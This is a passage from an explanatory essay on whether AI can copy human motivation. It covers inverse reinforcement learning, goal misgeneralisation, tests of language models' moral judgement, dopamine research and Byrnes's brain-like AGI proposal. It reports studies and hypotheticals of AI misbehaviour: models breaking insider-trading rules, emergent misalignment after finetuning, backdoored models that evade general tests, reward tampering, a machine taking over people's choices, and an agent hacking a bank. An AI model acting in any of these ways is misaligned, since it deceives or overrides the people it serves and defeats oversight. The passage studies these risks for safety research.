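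Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by regret, the difference between the reward that the best policy would earn from a situation s and the reward that the machine's policy earns:

Regret = V\*(s) − V^π(s)

An earlier result implies that, whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible, and the woman's behaviour can never rule that reward function out.

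This affects a proposal in the brain-inspired safety roadmap. Mineault and colleagues want to infer the brain's reward functions by combining inverse reinforcement learning with other methods, including training neural networks on particular tasks and comparing species. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, inverse reinforcement learning cannot identify these functions from behaviour alone, so the other methods have to do more than make its estimates more precise.

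### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference would justify dismissing the anti-rational woman as contrived. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program for the woman's complete policy is a million characters long. Running a planner on a reward function that together explain her policy reproduces that policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than a million characters. The indifferent explanation needs only the policy and a short instruction to ignore rewards, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

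Another equally short explanation pairs a rational planner with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the woman does and 0 to everything else. On this account she never makes a mistake, so if she misreads the address and leaves the wallet with a stranger, she wanted the stranger to have it.

The correct explanation probably takes more than a million characters, because it has to specify which of her acts are errors and how large the errors are. Human errors follow intricate patterns, and a full account of someone's goals and biases would have to get them right. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim about length as a conjecture. If it is false, the correct explanation is only as simple as the useless ones. Simplicity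 would still not distinguish R from −R, since switching between them takes two minus signs.

A program's length also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation was a single symbol, but they would first have to know which explanation was correct. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not make the method work either.

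### What could supply the missing assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Researchers cannot get these assumptions from observation. People make such assumptions all the time. If the woman realises she has left the wallet at the wrong house, groans and turns back, most onlookers would agree that she made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign that people share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity.

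A common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are noisily rational. They choose better actions more often, and their errors are random:

P(action) ∝ e^(value of the action)

Allowing for random errors when inferring people's goals from their behaviour works for occasional slips but not for regular ones. If a woman delivering wallets always mistakes a 7 for a 1, she will take wallets meant for number 7 to number 1. An observer who expected only random errors would wrongly infer that she likes the people at number 1.

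Researchers have tried to learn such biases from data. Some have built particular biases into the planner, such as a tendency to neglect the future, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. A more flexible method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts its many settings to fit what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try. The method does not contradict their theorem, because starting near rationality is itself a normative assumption. That assumption makes the anti-rational woman an unlikely result from the outset, and few people would object to that. It helps less with a man who gambles every weekend and says he wishes he did not, because people disagree about whether his gambling or his complaint shows what he wants.

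Researchers can also learn the planner from cases where the goal is known. Chess players generally want to win, so their bad moves show how people plan badly. The researchers then have to assume that people make similar mistakes when they deal with lost wallets.

Facts about the brain could also provide information about a person's goals that behaviour leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She might want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we could see whether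 she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are high or low.

This reply may be the most useful one for brain-inspired AI because it uses the algorithmic level to settle a question about the computational level. The theorem assumes that only the policy is known, so it does not apply to someone who can also inspect the procedure. For example, neuroscientists might find that the woman's choice depends on a representation of the owner's trouble and hardly at all on whether anyone is watching.

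Researchers would first have to know which brain activity represents the owner's trouble. Armstrong and Mindermann note that reading Alice's procedure works only if its variables mean what their names suggest, and neurons aren't labelled. Researchers would also have to decide which parts of the brain belong to the reward function and which to the planner. The brain's reward signals are an obvious place to start, but treating them as her reward function would be another assumption.

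### What is human motivation for?

Matching humans at the computational level also requires stating what human motivation is for. One candidate is reproductive fitness, or leaving as many surviving descendants as possible. Another is lifetime reward, the total score that the reward function in a person's brain gives over her life. A third is satisfied preferences, meaning that the world turns out as she wants, whether or not she ever learns of it. Ordinary actions such as eating, making friends and looking after children often serve all three, but in less ordinary choices the best option depends on which goal is used.

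| Choice | Reproductive fitness | Lifetime reward | Satisfied preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple who want no children use contraception | Usually a mistake | Right if they find life without children more rewarding | Right |
| A mother refuses a safe drug that would bring lifelong bliss but end her concern for her children | Right | A mistake | Right if she wants to go on caring for them |
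| A woman returns a stranger's wallet anonymously and never hears whether he got it | Probably a mistake | Right if returning it feels good enough | Right if he gets it |

Contraception is the clearest evidence that fitness is not what people pursue. Hundreds of millions of people use it, and they generally don't consider it a mistake. They keep using it after learning that it reduces their number of descendants, since that is why they chose it. A defender of fitness could still call this an error, but it differs from the woman's misreading of an address, which she corrects once she notices it.

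Some researchers have suggested that apparently irrational human habits were the best use of limited brainpower in the conditions our ancestors lived in. This idea could supply the missing facts about the human planner. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that applying it would be extremely hard in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly not the case.

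Natural selection could act only on what our ancestors did in the conditions they met. In those conditions, wanting sex and loving one's infants usually led to descendants, so brains with these motives spread without anyone needing to want descendants as such. Contraception now lets people have sex without having children. This also limits Pelczar's second argument, that our cognitive traits must be input-output traits because evolution selected brains for the behaviour they produce. Even if he is right, evolution never tested most of the input-output traits that matter in modern life.

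Fitness may describe the goal of a lineage of animals, reward the goal of the learning process in one brain, and preferences the goals of the adult whom that process produced. An engineer still has to choose among them. A machine that pursued its own lifetime reward might look for its equivalent of the drug, for example by tampering with whatever records its rewards. A machine with the woman's preferences would not tamper if doing so interfered with returning wallets, but its designers would need to know her preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed how hard those are to work out.

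Designers could instead tell a machine to satisfy other people's preferences. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that such a machine would gain by taking control of an imperfectly rational person's choices, since it could then make that person pursue their supposed goals perfectly. Most people would object, which suggests that they also care about making their own choices. Any statement of human goals that left this out would be seriously wrong.

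### Agents that were alike in training

Even when the reward function specifies the right goal, a learning machine may acquire a different one. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over a thousand simple agents to reach an object in a maze. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents to find a yellow line. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, a number that determined each network's starting weights and the mazes it saw. They then replaced the yellow line with two objects, a green line and a yellow gem.

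Most of the agents still moved about competently, but many now preferred the green line, while others preferred the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of the difference to how screens represent colour. Yellow consists of red and green light, so an agent could learn to find a yellow line through either channel. Their explanation is that agents relying on the green channel later went to the green line, and agents relying on the red channel went to the gem. This explanation did not account for every agent. In a larger run with 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, so a test of just ten agents would probably have missed it.

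All the agents in each run had the same reward function, learning algorithm and network design. They matched as learners at the computational and algorithmic levels, yet they came to pursue different things. A machine with human innate drives could likewise come to pursue different things from humans. However, these were tiny networks in an artificial maze, and human upbringing is far more varied.

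Varied training helps reduce goal misgeneralisation. In the best-known case, an agent ignored a coin once researchers had moved it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which reported the case, found that agents made this error less often when the coin's position had varied more during training. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed coins at random in the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a different training method. Its agent got the coin 71.7% of the time in levels where the coin had moved, even though it had no information about rewards in those levels. But the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem. Developers who want a machine to care about people may not know which features of its training to vary.

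### Do language models keep human-like values?

Large language models match human behaviour more closely than anything else engineers have built. They learn to predict text, much of it written by people, and developers then train them further to be helpful and harmless. Their moral judgements agree closely with people's on familiar questions, but some studies have found weaker agreement on unusual ones.

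Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short descriptions of behaviour from earlier research and asked people and four models to rate how ethical each was, from −4 to +4. The models' ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.97 or higher. The researchers then changed a few words in each description to change its meaning substantially, and the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. In one item, which resembles the wallet example, people gave an average of 3.36 to someone who finds an expensive briefcase and tries to locate its owner, but −0.47 to someone who tries to locate its key. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the two versions 3.64 and 3.74 respectively.

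The models seem to have responded to the familiar wording and missed the hint of snooping. All four were old by late 2026, and newer models might well notice the difference. The study is therefore weaker evidence about current models than it is that a model can agree with humans on familiar cases while following a different procedure.

Models can also agree with people's moral judgments but attribute different motives to the person being judged. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models about a physician who either stays silent about fraudulent billing or reports it. Like people, most of the models rated the physician who reported it more favourably. Every model also rated that physician's wish to help others as stronger, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, whereas people's ratings of this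 motive hardly changed. People were more inclined to suspect that physician of hostility towards a colleague, but the models showed no consistent change. The study measured the motives that models attributed to somebody else, so it does not show what the models themselves would pursue.

Tests of behaviour give mixed results. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports tests of seven models in a published scenario that gives them an opportunity for insider trading. Morally irrelevant changes to the wording strongly affected how often four of the models broke the rules. The other three, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, never did so in 27,000 trials. Their behaviour is consistent with a robust aversion to insider trading, but also with having learned to recognise this scenario and refuse.

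Further training on one subject can change how a model behaves on very different ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how a well-behaved model, after training on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, starts to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This largely does not happen if developers present the same code as material for a security course. A human programmer would be unlikely to change in that way after a month of writing careless code.

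Good conduct can also spread from narrow training. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that training a model in safe responses to harassment or illegal requests alone also made it safer on other subjects, including some that the researchers had removed from the training data. The paper connects the spread of both good and bad conduct to the "persona selection model", the hypothesis that language models first learn to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them. On this view, a model learns to simulate cruel people as well as kind ones from its training text, and its apparent values depend on which character is active.

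The character can shift even without further training. In simulated conversations, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models' internal activity stayed close to that of their usual assistant character during coding and writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional troubles or asked philosophical questions about the model's self-awareness. Such a shift doesn't necessarily lead to harmful behaviour, but it can happen in ordinary conversations where the user isn't trying to trick the model.

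Ordinary tests can miss a change in a model's character. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues, who produced models that misbehaved only when certain words or contexts were present. Diluting the bad training data, or adding harmless training afterwards, hid the problem from general tests, but the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training.

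*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern of internal activity that underlies the broad misbehaviour and was already present before the training on bad examples. Blocking this pattern throughout the training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no such training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. A developer who checked only the original model's answers could have seen good behaviour and missed the pattern that made the later misbehaviour possible.

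## What does neuroscience say human motivation consists of?

Behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants, so researchers who hope to copy human motivation have to study the brain. Several of their proposals assume that the brain contains a reward function, but neuroscientists cannot observe one directly. They record signals that a reward-driven learner would need, and they alter animals' bodily needs to see how their preferences shift. They also disagree about whether the brain assigns values to options at all. Most of this work uses rats, mice and monkeys, so applying it to human motives requires some inference.

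### Learning from surprise

The best-known evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger that a small group of neurons deep in the brain sends to areas involved in motivation and action. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared recordings of these neurons in monkeys to temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s.

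The algorithm estimates the value V of each situation, meaning the total reward likely to follow it, with later rewards counting for less. A learner that waited for all those rewards before checking its estimate would have to remember a great deal. Temporal-difference learning avoids this by comparing each estimate with the next one:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the animal has just left, s′ is the one it has entered, r is the reward it got on the way, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future reward. δ is the reward prediction error. It is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse, and the learner uses it to correct V(s).

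Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. The light comes at unpredictable moments, so the value of waiting for it stays near 0. Suppose also that γ is 0.9 and that the monkey corrects its estimate of the light's value by half of each error.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
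| Second | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| After many trials | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Next trial, with no juice | 0.9 | −1 | 0.5 |

At first the error occurs when the juice arrives, because only the juice is a surprise. Once the monkey has learned to expect juice after the light, the error occurs when the light appears instead. If the juice then doesn't come, the error is negative at the moment the juice was due.

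Dopamine neurons behaved in much the same way. Before training, most of them fired a short burst when the monkey got juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light instead and no longer responded to the juice. When the juice did not come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the time the juice should have arrived, more than a second after the light. Schultz and colleagues found these responses in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded.

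Later experiments tested whether the dopamine signal causes learning. If a rat has already learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound because it already expects the food. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a 2013 experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues artificially stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in this kind of situation. The rats then learned about the added cue as though the reward had surprised them.

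These findings concern how the animal learns (the algorithmic level) and which neurons carry the error (the implementation level), but they provide very little information about what the animal is learning to get. Schultz and colleagues list a measure of reward among the things a brain would need to compute δ, and their theory takes that measure as given. The same learning rule would work if the animal found juice rewarding or something arbitrary, such as hoarding string. DQN, the Atari-playing program, learned with a close relative of this rule, and nobody thinks it acquired human values.

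### What else dopamine might be doing

In recent years, researchers have challenged the theory that dopamine signals reward prediction errors. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) call the theory's original form "probably too simple".

Some dopamine signals have little to do with reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either was linked to food. The release tracked errors in predicting both the neutral cues and reward.

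Another dopamine signal seems to train habits. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, taught mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. In one brain region, the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mice turned. The rise shrank as the turn became a predictable response to the sound and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the sound. It did not change when the reward was larger or smaller than usual. When the researchers triggered dopamine release there artificially, the mice became more likely to repeat the same turn in response to the same sound. In the group's model, this signal could not teach a mouse to find rewards, but it could turn actions already learned through reward into fixed habits.

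There is also a rival account of the reward signal itself. A temporal-difference learner works forwards, from a cue to what will probably follow it. The rival, called ANCCR, works backwards. When a reward arrives, the animal updates its estimate of how often a given cue comes before that reward, and then converts this into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

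Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found a pattern that fits the backward-looking account. They taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water. Mice that waited about a minute between trials needed 94 trials to learn this, while mice that waited ten minutes needed only 8.8. Both groups took about the same total time, so the extra trials did not speed up learning. Dopamine responses to the tone showed the same tenfold difference. For gaps from 30 seconds to ten minutes, the number of trials needed fell in proportion to the length of the gap, but with gaps of an hour the mice needed more trials than this rule predicted. In standard temporal-difference models, the modeller chooses the speed of learning, and the versions that Burke and colleagues tried could not reproduce the pattern.

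An earlier experiment favoured temporal-difference models over ANCCR. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, trained mice to expect water after an odour and then gave them extra water at other times. When the extra water came without warning, the mice licked less at the odour and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different odour announced the extra water, the licking did not change and the dopamine response fell less. ANCCR predicts the same result in both cases. A temporal-difference model can explain the difference, because unannounced water makes the waiting period more valuable, so the odour is less of an improvement. But this explanation depends on how the modeller divides the task into situations. A version that assumed perfect timing wrongly predicted a fall in both cases.

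A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), interprets these results as reaffirming the temporal-difference theory. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that the mice may have come to treat the two odours as equivalent. Every reward would then still follow "an odour", so a backward-looking learner would also keep the original association. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to greatly improve the temporal-difference framework or to abandon it.

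This argument about forwards and backwards may matter less for human values than you would expect from how heated it is. Under both theories, some events, such as sugar or a shock, matter to an animal before any training. The theories differ on how the animal connects other events to them. Engineers would need to know which theory is right if they wanted to match the brain's algorithm, but not if they only wanted to match its reward function. The evidence about neutral cues and habits is a bigger problem for them whichever of these they wanted to match, because it means that reward is not the only thing that trains behaviour.

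### Why juice counts as a reward

One could define reward as whatever animals seek, but then it would explain nothing to say that animals seek reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, avoid this circle by defining reward in terms of the body. They describe the body's state H as a list of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar. Each quantity hᵢ has a set point hᵢ\*, the level at which the body works best. The animal's drive D is its distance from all the set points together:

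D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The exponents n and m control how steeply drive rises with need. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal three units short of food has a drive of 9. A meal that supplies one unit lowers the drive to 4, so the reward is 5. For an animal only two units short, the same meal lowers the drive from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. Food is therefore worth more to a hungrier animal. If the first animal is also three units short of water, the meal lowers its drive from about 12.7 to 9.8, and the reward drops to 2.9. Real animals show this kind of competition between needs. Hunger, for example, inhibits sexual behaviour.

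Keramati and Gutkin proved that the policy that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time, provided that later rewards count for less. Without this discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so an animal could nearly starve along the way without lowering its total reward. They present their theory as a hypothesis at the algorithmic level, but the proof also gives a reason why this is the right thing to compute, which Marr asked for at the computational level.

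The brain does not seem to measure the fall in drive directly. In an older experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates K from taste and smell, which would also explain why animals work for saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. If so, the innate reward function responds to signs of bodily benefit, and it can reward an animal for something that does not benefit its body.

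It is harder to see how the theory explains the woman with the wallet, since nothing in her body returns to a set point when the owner gets his cash back. Some rewards clearly don't depend on food or warmth. An essay in Asterisk magazine describes how young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the remembered one, so the reward comes from comparing a sound with a memory. This response switches off when the bird sings to a mate. Byrnes, whose ideas the essay explains, thinks that human social rewards likewise connect innate circuits to learned concepts such as "friend". Songbirds show that a brain can produce rewards of this general kind, though copying a song is very different from caring about a stranger.

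### A taste that rats had always hated

Salt is a good test of whether animals store the values of things or recalculate them each time. By the formula above, if a rat has enough sodium, two units of salt raise its drive from 0 to 4, so the reward is −4. If the rat is three units short of sodium, the same amount of salt lowers its drive from 9 to 1, so the reward is +8.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that whenever a certain metal lever slid into the cage, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea in their mouths. The rats learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then used injections to cause a severe sodium shortage, which the rats had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, without any salt, the rats ran to it and gnawed it, even though they had only ever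 found intense saltiness disgusting.

A simple temporal-difference learner could not do this. Suppose its stored value for the lever is −1 after all those bad tastes. The injections change what the body needs, but they provide no new experience of the lever or of salt, so there is no prediction error to correct the stored value. The learner should keep retreating until it has tasted salt in its new state and the taste has been rewarding. Including the body's state in the description of the situation doesn't help, because the learner has never encountered "lever while short of sodium" and should give it a neutral value, or a negative one if it generalises from the past. Multiplying stored values by the strength of the current appetite doesn't help either, because a negative value stays negative.

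The effect also occurs with tastes. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes earlier studies in which rats tasted a sour or bitter liquid mixed with salt. When the rats later ran short of sodium, they sought out and drank the same liquid without salt, even if they had never tasted salt while short of sodium.

The rats must have remembered what the lever led to, and something in their brains must have evaluated that outcome according to their current need. Keramati and Gutkin's theory allows for this if the animal predicts an outcome and calculates the resulting fall in drive before the outcome arrives, and they outline such a version. Dopamine responses also depend on the body's needs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that tasting salt lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below normal, but after sodium depletion it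 produced larger peaks than sugar did.

This is probably the strongest evidence that genes set part of a reward function, because the rats had no opportunity to learn that salt would be good for them. It also gives some support for extending to motivation Marr's point about vision, that different algorithms for the same task can behave differently in difficult conditions. A rat that looked up stored values and a rat that recalculated them would have behaved identically until the injections. Similarly, an AI trained on a list of what people value in ordinary conditions could match people in those conditions and still go wrong when conditions changed. It is uncertain how widely this applies, though, because *Limbic control* notes that salt may be the only food that switches between punishing and rewarding depending on the state of the body.

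### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge, one of the two researchers behind the salt experiment, has long argued that the brain handles liking and wanting separately. He uses "liking", in quotation marks, for the pleasurable reaction to a reward, and "wanting" for the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts. Neither is the same as a considered desire. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces this idea of "wanting" to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed that cues take on some of the motivating power of the rewards they predict, and Toates added that its strength depends on the body's current state.

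Testing the split requires a measure of pleasure that does not depend on how hard an animal works. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in a part of rats' brains that is important for motivation. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips as much as before when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. Susana Peciña, Berridge and others tested mutant mice with unusually high dopamine levels. These mice ran to a sweet reward faster and with fewer pauses than normal mice, but their faces showed no extra pleasure when they tasted sugar.

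Together these results make a good case that dopamine matters more for "wanting" than for "liking". However, they depend on inferring pleasure from rats' facial expressions, and a sceptic could say that lip-licking is only a reflex. The salt experiment shows that a cue can attract an animal to something it has never enjoyed. But it is limited evidence for separating "wanting" from "liking", because sodium shortage also makes salt taste better, so the rats would have "liked" the salt as well as "wanted" it as soon as they tasted it.

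If the split exists in people, the phrase "human reward function" is ambiguous. In temporal-difference learning, the single number r trains the learner and the values built from it guide its choices, with no separate quantity for pleasure. The sight of banknotes in a lost wallet might exert a strong pull on a person even though she would not enjoy spending them, and on reflection she might want to give them back. An engineer would get a different account of what she values depending on whether he measured the pull, the pleasure or the considered wish. The considered wish seems closest to what she cares about for its own sake, but we can learn least about it from dopamine recordings.

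### Does the brain have a common currency?

People often have to choose between very different things. The woman on the platform could weigh the cash, her tired feet and the owner's worry. Many neuroscientists think that the brain values such considerations on a single scale, called a common currency, and picks the option with the highest total. Montague, King-Casas and Cohen (2006) reviewed brain-imaging studies and found a consistent set of brain responses to rewards ranging from squirts of juice to cultural artefacts.

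The most influential recordings come from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad had monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey found one drop of juice A as attractive as three drops of juice B, A was worth three times as much to it. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of the chosen juice on this scale, regardless of which juice it was or where the monkey had to look to choose it. Other neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, or which juice the monkey chose. Padoa-Schioppa's group later found that electrically stimulating the area could shift monkeys' choices, which suggests that these signals help cause the choices.

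In *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (2021), Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv accept that many neurons' activity correlates with value but doubt that the brain ordinarily computes value in order to choose. More valuable options also attract more attention and cause more excitement, for instance, so a neuron that tracked either would seem to track value. People can often choose by a rule of thumb, such as comparing two flats on rent alone, without calculating each option's overall value. Animals can also learn which actions to take without storing a value for each one, by becoming more inclined to repeat those that work out well.

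If someone's choices among a set of options are consistent enough, an economist can always assign numbers to the options so that the person picks the one with the highest number. But this doesn't show that anything in the person's brain corresponds to those numbers. People's choices are also not always that consistent. Sophie Bavard, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had volunteers learn about options in separate pairs and then choose between options from different pairs. The volunteers tended to prefer the better option from a low-paying pair to the worse option from a high-paying pair, even when the second paid more. They seem to have learned how each option compared with the other in its pair, rather than its value on a single scale.

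Recent work has not settled whether the brain makes choices by computing values. Researchers knew that stimulating dopamine neurons makes an animal repeat an action, but they had mostly measured behaviour. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) reports that the stimulation also creates signals of value in the neurons downstream. However, Greenstreet and colleagues described a dopamine signal that reinforces repetition whatever the reward, which fits better with Hayden and Niv's view that much choice needs no values. The brain may well make some choices by computing values and others without them. In a review of reward recordings, Schultz (2015) notes that he was studying one neuron at a time in brains with more than two billion of them. Monkeys that have made thousands of choices between juices may also have learned to calculate in a way that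 they would not in the wild.

### One goal or several processes?

A person could have inner conflicts and still have only one goal. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, hunger and thirst compete, but the animal is reducing a single quantity. If all human motivation worked like this, engineers could in principle write it as one function, however many terms it needed.

The more serious difficulty is that processes in the same brain can prompt different acts. The woman might turn towards the lost-property office out of habit, while also being tempted by the cash and wanting to find the owner herself because she is thinking of his trouble. Each tendency has its own history of training, and the habit may no longer depend on reward at all. Which tendency prevails could depend on how tired or hurried she is, and neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain resolves such conflicts.

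One could still define a reward function that her final choices maximise, like Armstrong and Mindermann's function that rewards whatever a person does. Such a function would not help predict what she would do in an unfamiliar situation. A single goal is informative only if it was already active before the choice, as the rats' need for sodium was.

The brain probably has a reward function in a limited sense. Genes make some events rewarding or unpleasant, depending on the state of the body, and those events drive a good deal of learning. There is much less reason to think that a person's overall behaviour maximises reward. The evidence for innate rewards partly supports Byrnes's proposal to copy them, but a machine with the same rewards might pursue them more persistently than any human has. Habit, passing attractions and changing needs limit how far a person pursues any one reward, and a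 machine with a single efficient planner would lack those limits.

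## Which parts of the brain's motivational system would an AI have to copy?

Neuroscientists best understand the innate rewards for food, water and salt, but the ones that matter most for safe AI concern other people. Something in the woman's brain makes a stranger's relief at getting his wallet back worth a trip across town. Steven Byrnes has the most detailed proposal for what causes this and how engineers could copy it. He aims for a match at the computational level. But nobody can write "other people's relief" into a reward function without a procedure for detecting it, so in practice his proposal depends mostly on a match at the algorithmic level.

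### The same learner with different drives

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the amygdala and the cerebellum. Genes supply its learning algorithms, but everything it stores comes from experience, so its outputs are close to random early in life. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It contains rules that genes specify, such as which muscles to contract when vomiting or how to respond when the body is short of food. It also sends the rewards that train the Learning Subsystem.

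On this account, squirrels and people want different things largely because different rewards train their brains. Both have a cortex that learns in roughly the same way, but a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, while a person's might reward gaining status. Similarly, one learning program can become good at chess or at Go, depending on its rewards and what it observes. An engineer who copied only the Learning Subsystem would get a machine that learned like a person but had no particular reason to want what people want.

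Byrnes thinks some drives are probably necessary for any general intelligence, such as curiosity and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to human speech. Humans also have drives that general intelligence doesn't require, such as hunger, fear of spiders and the social instincts. Programmers could also invent drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes expects developers to combine the necessary drives with invented ones, which are easy to program and work well at first. An AI with the bank-balance drive, for example, would earn money honestly until it became capable enough to hack the bank's website.

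Parts of this picture are well supported. Mice have a brainstem circuit that makes them run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Newborn babies attend to faces. The claim that nearly all the rest of the brain learns from scratch is more open to dispute. Byrnes rejects the old theory that a human brain is a lizard's brain with newer layers on top, though his division resembles it. He notes that the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of the supposedly newer layers.

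### Detecting what a stranger feels

Rewards come from the Steering Subsystem, but the idea of the wallet's owner exists only in the Learning Subsystem, as a learned pattern of activity. Genes cannot specify a connection from "the owner is upset" to a reward, because nothing determines in advance which neurons will encode that thought. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. He proposed a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and released a third version as a preprint in May 2026. He wanted something like readable program code that neurons could run, that would fit how people behave and that would make evolutionary sense. Together, these requirements come close to covering all three of Marr's levels.

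The process starts with crude detectors in the brainstem for faces, voices, ways of walking and other signs of a human. They resemble an innate spider detector, which also reacts to centipedes and misses a spider that sits still. Byrnes proposes that all of them can switch on a common signal, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, where a conspecific is a member of one's own species.

These detectors are of little use in the case of the woman on the platform, because the owner isn't there. Byrnes uses what he calls short-term predictors to explain how merely thinking about the owner could switch on the flag. Each is a small learning circuit that receives signals about what a person is currently thinking and predicts one innate reaction. It corrects itself whenever the actual reaction differs from the prediction.

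If spiders have often made a man jumpy, the predictor learns to respond to cobwebs, the word "spider" and a warning that one is behind him. It can then make him jumpy without any spider in view. Similarly, a predictor that had learned from years of real encounters with people could switch on the flag when the woman thinks about the owner.

A predictor that learned all the time would learn false associations. Suppose she is daydreaming about lunch when a spider runs across the platform. Without some safeguard, the predictor might connect lunch with fear. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem forces her attention onto the spider, so she stops thinking about lunch, and that the predictor learns only while she is attending to what she sees. In this way, genes can influence what the predictors learn without specifying anything about lunch.

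The same kind of control could let the brain detect someone else's feelings. The cortex has learned patterns that represent feelings such as tension and pleasure, and these patterns normally have to match signals from one's own body. According to Byrnes, when the flag comes on, the brain stops attending to those signals for a fraction of a second, and the patterns settle into whatever fits the woman's other thoughts. Since she is thinking about the owner, they represent how he seems to feel. A predictor that learned from her own body that the pattern for displeasure goes with real displeasure now gives the same output when the pattern represents his displeasure. When this output coincides with the flag, the Steering Subsystem has a signal that someone else is unhappy.

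The predictor must not learn while she is thinking of his displeasure. Otherwise it would learn that her own body shows no displeasure at such times, and would gradually stop responding to other people's feelings.

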